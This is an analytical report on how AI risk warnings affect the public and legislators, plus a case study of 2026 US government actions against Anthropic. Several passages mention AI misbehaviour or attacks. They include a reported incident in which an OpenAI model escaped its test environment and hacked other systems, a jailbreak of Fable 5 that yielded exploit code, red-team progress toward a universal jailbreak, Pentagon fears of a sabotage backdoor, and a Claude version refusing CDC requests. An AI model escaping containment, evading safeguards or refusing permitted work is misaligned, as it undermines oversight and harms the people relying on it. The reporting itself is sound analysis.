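Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, who could be distracted even if the public isn't. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

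Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the argument step by step. They identified four ways in which talk of existential risk is supposed to distract from present harms:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies direct public discussion toward the future.
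- It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.

For each of the four, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They found little support for any of them. Investment did rise, for example, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. On legislation, they pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Biden's AI order also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

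These examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, but not how many more laws on present harms would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction. The vetoed bill also took up legislators' time before it reached Newsom. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so he has a stake in the answer.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on getting legislators' attention with messages about AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got a story about AI, some got expert information, and the rest got only background on the think tank. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about competition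 with China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

Schiff and Schiff measured offices' engagement with their emails by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Emails containing stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the background email, and emails containing expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the background email, 13 or 14 would have responded to a story. Offices were as interested in ethical problems as in competition with China, which suggests that politicians can take an interest in AI without being told it is a race. But a click, perhaps by an assistant, is weak evidence of how a politician would vote, and none of the emails was about extinction.

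Researchers could adapt this method to test whether warnings about existential risk distract legislators from other AI risks. They could email a random half of legislative offices about existential risk, then invite every office to a briefing on deepfakes a week later. If fewer offices from the emailed half came than from the other half, that would be evidence of distraction.

### Opinions before and after a warning

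Two studies from 2026 asked people for their views before and after a strong warning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were human, such as by saying that a model "thinks", affects people's views. They recruited Americans online and analyzed answers from 815 who passed a reading test. Most read neutral articles in either humanlike or mechanical language, and the wording made little difference to their views.

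Another 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. One passage said AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", a comparison much like the one Sanders quoted from the head of the CIA. Afterwards, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

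Hou and colleagues reported the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The Bayes factor for safety testing was about 37, meaning the answers were about 37 times as probable if people's views had changed as if they hadn't. For AI's effect on society, it was about 147,000. These figures don't measure the size of the change. The packet had little or no effect on overall views about AI replacing human work or on how much people blamed users and developers for harm. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI, a central fear in warnings about existential risk.

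The result for safety testing could matter because a government that calls a model safe will often rely on tests. If warnings make people doubt those tests, later reassurances may be harder to believe. But Hou and colleagues didn't compare the Doomsday readers with the people who had read neutral articles. They also asked everyone one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it. If the second set tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people read. The result for AI's effect on society is more secure because that question stayed the same.

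For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

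People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

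People new to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who said they had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Experts may have been harder to persuade because they had already heard the arguments, but ten people are too few to be sure. People also described their earlier knowledge only after the event, so the talk may have affected how much they thought they had known.

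The Harvard survey had no control group, so we don't know how much of the change came from the talk's arguments rather than, say, pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and began with much higher estimates than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The survey also asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. The speaker was one of the survey's two authors.

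The study also can't show whether people's views became more accurate. Confidence in their estimates rose along with the estimates, most of all among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive talk with bad arguments could have had the same effect.

### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Politicians who want people to act on a warning about AI may do better to talk about jobs than extinction, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The study surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

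Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. On average, a person saw each message three or four times. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most motivating more often than as least motivating, and below zero if they do the opposite. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

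Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary says existential risk came last "across all demographics", but the detailed results show that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people.

The method ranks messages but doesn't show whether any of them works. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages persuaded everyone to sign a petition or none persuaded anyone. People are also poor judges of what will make them act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected their own risk of losing one with political action. Three messages are too few to represent a theme, and one odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the score for mental health.

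The Seismic Foundation, where two of the four authors work, wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. The team accepts that AI could cause extinction and hopes that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to laws, such as mandatory safety tests, that also reduce catastrophic risks. These motives show how a campaigner could use the ranking, though they don't make it wrong. A politician who worries most about extinction might talk mainly about jobs because jobs win support, so politicians' public warnings may not reflect their main concern.

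Trippenbach and colleagues suggested three reasons why warnings of extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledged that nobody had directly tested these explanations for AI.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the third reason on two other subjects: cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). One group used an AI program to write a story about how the problem would affect their own lives. For science funding, they imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. A second group read an expert's story on the same subject, and a third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

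Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to both problems than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But support for action rose much more for satellites (0.54 standard deviations) than for science funding (0.16). Compared with the unrelated writing task, the effect on views about science funding was too small to distinguish from zero.

So a danger can feel more personal without making people much more willing to support a policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites, because the subject divides people less. They also asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. In both, the technique tended to work better on people who knew little about the subject, much as the Harvard talk did. If AI follows the same pattern, personal stories will become less effective as people learn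 more about AI and the parties take sides on it.

### Does the race argument persuade people?

One of the earliest experiments on AI messages was about rivalry with China. In a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none:

- One said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official at the National Security Council.
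- One said an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened an arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

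The official's call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect, but that doesn't show that race arguments fail, because everyone in the experiment, including people who read no article, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". That sentence may have persuaded some people before the articles could. A better comparison group would have read nothing about a race.

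The experiment also can't separate what the articles said from whom they quoted. Musk's article may have worked because of its argument or because people admired him, and many Americans' opinions of him have changed since 2019. People also didn't treat investment and cooperation as opposites, which makes it harder to predict policy from their answers. Of those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted to invest more in military AI.

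### Company leaders and a real incident

The research company Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people listening to a message turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026.

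In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that later risks no longer seemed like implausible "fearmongering".

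People have reason to wonder about the motive of an executive who calls their own product dangerous, but they can judge an incident for themselves. That would suggest governments should publish evidence rather than rely on the authority of whoever gives the warning. But Engagious changed several things at once. In the August script, it also acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. An experiment could separate the effects by giving some people the executives' warnings, some the incident, some both and some neither.

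These groups were small and not randomized, and Engagious designed them to find persuasive messages. Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation. Participants found it weak, but they might have responded better to a script written by people who believed the argument.

Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. That matches the polls, in which many people want safety tests for ordinary reasons. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" If those reactions are typical, a politician may not need to exaggerate the danger to win support for a modest rule, though it might be harder to win support for an outright ban on superintelligence without fear.

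### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested what happens to trust after an official AI warning or reassurance proves wrong, and no other published experiment appears to have either. The studies mostly measured whether a message worked at the time, but a false alarm causes harm later, when the official needs people to believe the next warning.

Researchers have paid even less attention to reassurance. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. Positive accounts reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidizing some uses of it. Government claims that AI is safe might reduce support for regulation in the same way, but the experiment didn't test them.

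*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers and AI researchers. It found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. This is evidence about the reactions people fear, and the public may actually be more forgiving. If so, officials may be needlessly keeping quiet about some dangers.

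The closest model for the missing experiment comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment that asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read a confident statement that the vaccine was 60% effective. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

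The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had read the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The cautious statement therefore protected some of the government's credibility, even though it was also wrong, since 40% is outside the range it gave.

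The trial leaves some doubt about why people reacted as they did. The confident representative also promised that the vaccine would allow the government to lift restrictions, while the cautious one said only that it might, so people may have been reacting to the promise rather than the number. They were also judging an imaginary announcement, and they learned within minutes, rather than weeks, that it was wrong.

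*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that people found information less trustworthy when it came with a vague admission of uncertainty, and that the effect was smaller when the admission included a numerical range. Officials warning about AI might therefore keep more trust by saying "between 5% and 20%" than by saying "there is some uncertainty", provided they have evidence for the numbers.

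### A design that would test it

Researchers could adapt the vaccine trial to AI by surveying the same people twice, a month apart. In the first survey, everyone would read a fictional agency's statement about a new AI model. Some would read a warning that the model could shut down hospital computers, and others a reassurance that it couldn't. Half of each group would read a confident version, and the other half a version with a numerical range. The researchers would need to keep everything else the same, including any promises.

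A month later, the experiment would randomly assign participants to four groups. One would hear nothing new, and another would learn that the agency had been right. The other two would learn that it had been wrong, either despite good evidence at the time or because its officials had ignored serious doubts. Comparing these last two groups would show whether people apply the evidence test as well as the outcome test. If trust fell equally in both, having had good evidence would do little to protect honest officials who turned out to be wrong.

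The group that hears nothing new matters because trust can change for unrelated reasons. Suppose people rate their trust in the agency from 0 to 100 after reading its warning, and these invented results follow:

| What people learn a month later | First rating | Second rating | Change compared with no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60 | 58 | – |
| The warning was right | 60 | 62 | +4 |
| The warning was a false alarm | 60 | 46 | −12 |

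The false alarm would have lowered trust three times as much as a correct warning raised it, the kind of asymmetry Slovic described. The same comparison for reassurances would show whether people lose more trust in officials who frighten them needlessly or in officials who fail to warn them.

Researchers should ask separately about the agency's honesty and its competence. They should also ask about trust in AI companies, since Bullock and colleagues found that it is distinct from trust in government. Support for regulation needs its own question because Lundgren and Tallberg found that it has little connection with trust in government. A false alarm could therefore ruin an agency's reputation without making people want fewer rules.

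The most useful measure would come at the end, when everyone reads a new warning about a different model. Half would see it attributed to the same agency and half to another. People would then estimate the chance that the danger was real and say what they would do about it. If belief fell only in warnings from the first agency, that would suggest a careless agency mainly damages its own credibility. If it fell for both agencies, one agency's mistakes would also be reducing trust in careful officials elsewhere.

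This design has 16 groups because it combines two kinds of statement, two versions of each, and four possible sequels. Researchers would need about 525 people per group, or 8,400 in total, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. They would have to recruit 11,200 if a quarter of participants did not return for the second survey, which is only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

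People may forgive an imaginary agency more easily than a real one, and researchers can't ethically issue false warnings in a real agency's name. They could partly solve these problems with a game played for money, borrowing from research on weather warnings, where false alarms are common. In each round, an adviser would say whether an AI system was about to fail, and players would decide whether to pay for protection. Advisers would differ in how often they raised false alarms. Players who ignored a correct warning would lose money, so their choices would show how many false alarms it takes before people stop listening.

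## When the US government cited a security threat: the 2026 actions against Anthropic

Unlike participants in an experiment, who can learn within minutes whether a warning was correct, the public may never find out about a real one because officials can keep the evidence secret. In 2026 the US government twice cited a security threat when it acted against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models in June. A lawsuit made the Pentagon's evidence public, but the government has published almost none of its evidence for the June order.

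### From Amazon's warning to the end of the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. Security researchers call a way around such safeguards a jailbreak.

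On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and had a financial reason to keep quiet. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, cited an unspecified "national security threat", and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order under export-control law at 5:21 p.m. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.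 The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the US government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

Two weeks of talks followed. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department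 could bring the restrictions back.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it agreed, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Its agreement therefore does not show that it had been wrong. The withdrawal came after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, so it does not show that the government had been wrong either.

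### How the reasons varied

Officials and unnamed sources explained the order in several ways.

| Reason | Who gave it | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak of Fable 5 | David Sacks, a White House adviser, and unnamed officials | Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's method worked but called it narrow |
| Suspected use of the jailbreak by a Chinese-linked group | Unnamed sources | Nothing |
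| Anthropic's "recklessness" | An unnamed senior official | Conflicting accounts of the same phone calls |
| The risks of letting the model spread | Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls | Nothing |

All four could be true together, but they call for different remedies. A ban on foreign users made some sense if the main worry was Chinese access. If the worry was the jailbreak, nationality was irrelevant, because an American criminal could have used the same method. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because it forced Anthropic to shut the models down completely. Commerce may have chosen export controls simply because they take effect immediately.

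The Chinese connection is the least supported of the four. Nolan noted that Semafor reported the suspicion but could not establish how the government had reached it. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the fullest account of the administration's complaint about the company's behavior. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's June order on voluntarily sharing new models with the government. In their view, Anthropic had long called for government safety checks and then brushed off the first serious one. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

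A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. That may be compatible with Sacks's account, since Amodei seems to have argued that the problem was too small to justify a shutdown. Officials say they spent hours asking for cooperation, while the company says it got 90 minutes. Both accounts could be true, since the letter came more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call.

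The two sides' accounts conflict. The senior official said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei, its chief executive, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached, while the company's side denied that there was any retreat. Where he was doesn't affect how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's attitude matters to the case for the order only if the flaw was serious, because an uncooperative company might then leave a dangerous gap open for longer.

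### Was the finding narrow?

Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few known, minor software flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on the day the order ended, describes the company's own tests. Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those tests are sound, foreign users cut off by the order could still get the capabilities described in the Amazon report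 from other models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter told Sy and Hudgins in a June interview for PBS that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers also signed an open letter saying there was no "real risk to justify" the order, though their opinion carries less weight if they hadn't read the report.

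The best outside evidence for the government's side came from Britain's AI Security Institute. The head of its red team, which tests safeguards by attacking them, said the institute had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities rather than just one. Anthropic said nobody had completed one, which is consistent with the British statement, but an official who had read that statement could reasonably fear that someone soon would. It is unclear whether the statement influenced the order.

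Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides compared different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced so far with what other models could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos, which is a comparison of what the models could do with no safeguards at all. Even if the jailbreak had produced nothing dangerous so far, it gave good reason to worry about Fable's other safeguards. The most important question was whether those would have held, and neither the Amazon report nor Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could settle it.

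### Anthropic's own warnings

Anthropic had itself warned that the underlying model could be dangerous before the government issued its order. When it announced an earlier version of Mythos in April, it kept the model from the public and said that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that if Mythos was that dangerous, Fable might be too, and that Anthropic bore some responsibility for any overreaction. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat from frontier models and asked for mandatory testing by outsiders (*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Just Security).

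Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Thierer, who wrote about technopanics, also said Anthropic had invited sweeping controls, though he objected to the order.

Anthropic's warnings implied that Fable 5 was safe only as long as its safeguards worked, so a report that someone had bypassed them ought to alarm a government that believed Anthropic. But the warnings were not evidence of the extent to which Amazon had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic had also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, so it could object to this order without contradicting itself.

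### Who reviewed the order

In July, Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses. But Commerce had used a private letter telling one company that it needed a license, and such letters don't require the other departments' formal approval. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply to everyone.

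Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. The order came less than a day after Amazon's warning, so any assessment of Amazon's finding must have been quick. CAISI may already have been familiar with the model, because Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before release.

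The public knows CAISI's view mainly through Anthropic, the company it was testing. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to weaken the case for the order, since it covers the safeguards that Amazon got past, though strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model this capable. Anthropic did not say when the tests took place. If CAISI reached this view before 12 June, the department acted against the findings of its own experts, but if it did so afterwards, the tests may be why the department relented.

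### Did officials overstate the June threat?

Officials were right that Fable's safeguards had a gap, and Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Officials also claimed that the gap threatened national security badly enough to justify an immediate shutdown. The published evidence doesn't support that claim, and most experts known to have read the Amazon report reject it. However, the evidence test depends on what officials knew, and they have not said, so the charge of threat inflation is plausible but unproven.

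A small chance of disaster can justify a precaution, but this one had downsides. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5, according to Anthropic. Organizations using Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own software lost access to it for two weeks.

Some critics suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with the company, which Sacks denied. The government later asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. This supports Sacks's denial, because a government interested only in punishing Anthropic would have had no reason to make that request.

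The outcome test is little help because the models were off for most of the 18 days the order lasted, and the gap was mostly closed when they came back. An absence of attacks would therefore fit both a false alarm and a successful warning. The weaker models offer a partial check because they stayed available. If they could do what the Amazon report described, the public had access to that ability throughout.

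### The Pentagon's designation

The earlier dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

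On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump wrote that the company was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

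Some agencies cut off Claude the same day. In securitization theory's terms, the audience that mattered was officials and contractors, many of whom complied before the Pentagon had written down its reasons. The only analysis behind the designation is a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the announcement. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had been negotiating the contract with Amodei.

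The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations, perhaps through a hidden "backdoor". The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do this. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version first. The government eventually stopped defending the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

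The government's next argument was about whether it could trust Anthropic. In the memo, it complained that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, and a commercial version of Claude that had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in a negotiating meeting that the Pentagon call for permission if it needed an exception to the limits.

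These incidents raise a real concern, even if they don't suggest sabotage. A commander would not want to depend on a tool that might refuse an order, or on a supplier that must approve exceptions. The administration later extended this concern to every supplier. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June said that no company should be able to disable AI systems that national security staff depend on.

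### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon made parallel designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. She also found that it had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had misapplied the law.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. It noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being designated a supply-chain risk. Lin was not persuaded, because the disputed limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon gave the company a high-level security clearance and praised its work. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

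She also found the government's behavior hard to reconcile with real fear. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos. She cited Hegseth's threat to compel the company to supply Claude too, but that is weaker evidence. The Pentagon could have considered Claude both essential and unreliable, as a hospital might depend on a generator it doesn't trust.

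On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

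The courts differed partly over what counts as a supply-chain risk. Lin read the law before her as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, such as planting malicious code. The majority in Washington accepted that, under the law before it, open restrictions could also create a risk. The judges also differed over how far to defer to the military. In April, the same appeals court refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even allowing for these differences, the two courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech about much the same events.

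Hegseth overstated the September ruling when he posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". The majority decided that he had enough support to act within his authority, which is different from establishing that Anthropic was likely to do harm. The company's supporters would also be wrong to treat Lin's ruling as final. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018. In November, the Washington case was still open and Lin's ruling remained in effect.

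### Did officials overstate the Pentagon's threat?

The evidence test gives a clearer result here than for the June order. The claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation went beyond the evidence, and the government no longer defends it. That claim was threat inflation, whether Michael was misleading people or had misunderstood the technology. The narrower claim, that a model with contractual limits might not suit every military task, passes the test because Anthropic openly said it would not allow two uses. This explains why the Pentagon might choose another supplier, but not why it barred contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for that ban.

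The Pentagon said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious changes, but it did not tell Lin's court that it had found any. On the outcome test, this counts against the sabotage claim but doesn't disprove it, because the warning was about what the company might do in the future.

### The problem of secret evidence

People often give officials the benefit of the doubt on national security because they assume the government knows more than it can say. In the California case, the government apparently had no such undisclosed knowledge. It filed its whole record on the court's public docket, and the record contained no hidden proof of sabotage. A few details are still missing, such as which executive questioned the military operation and why.

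That result doesn't show what lies behind the June order, where there was no comparable lawsuit to force disclosure. The public still has not seen:

- Amazon's report, or what the other companies told officials
- any evidence that a Chinese-linked group used the jailbreak
- the government's own assessment of the risk, including who wrote it and when
- CAISI's test results

Some secrecy was reasonable until Anthropic had blocked the method. But the government could have said how serious the finding was without explaining how the method worked. Intelligence about a Chinese group might need protection for longer, though officials could at least confirm whether it played any part in the decision.

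With a published evidence standard, both sides would have known in advance what kind of finding justifies a shutdown. Anthropic noted that no agreed standard exists and proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first. A government shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by a company it regulates, but even with a stricter one, the two sides would have argued about the model's abilities rather than Anthropic's attitude. Anthropic also could hardly have called the demand a misunderstanding if the finding had met the standard.

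The Pentagon case shows that a standard is not enough if nobody enforces it. The law that Lin applied already required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives.

Independent review would probably have changed the Pentagon case more. Someone who was not negotiating the contract could have asked Anthropic whether it had access to installed models and checked the answer with the Pentagon's engineers. In June, reviewers could have run the Amazon demonstration on weaker models, as Anthropic later did, and asked the British testers how close they were to a universal jailbreak. In an emergency, officials could act first, and the order would lapse after, say, ten days unless the reviewers confirmed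 the danger. Reviewers would need security clearances and would sometimes be wrong, and a company might use the process to stall.

A disclosure deadline would have let people judge both actions afterwards, though it would not have stopped either. If the Commerce Department had been required to publish its reasons, without technical details, within 60 days of lifting the order, experts without ties to either side could have said by the end of August whether the alarm was justified. Most people wouldn't have read the document, but reporters and members of Congress could have checked it. Officials who expected to publish their reasons would also have had an incentive to record them before acting.

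## Official reassurance and the events that tested it

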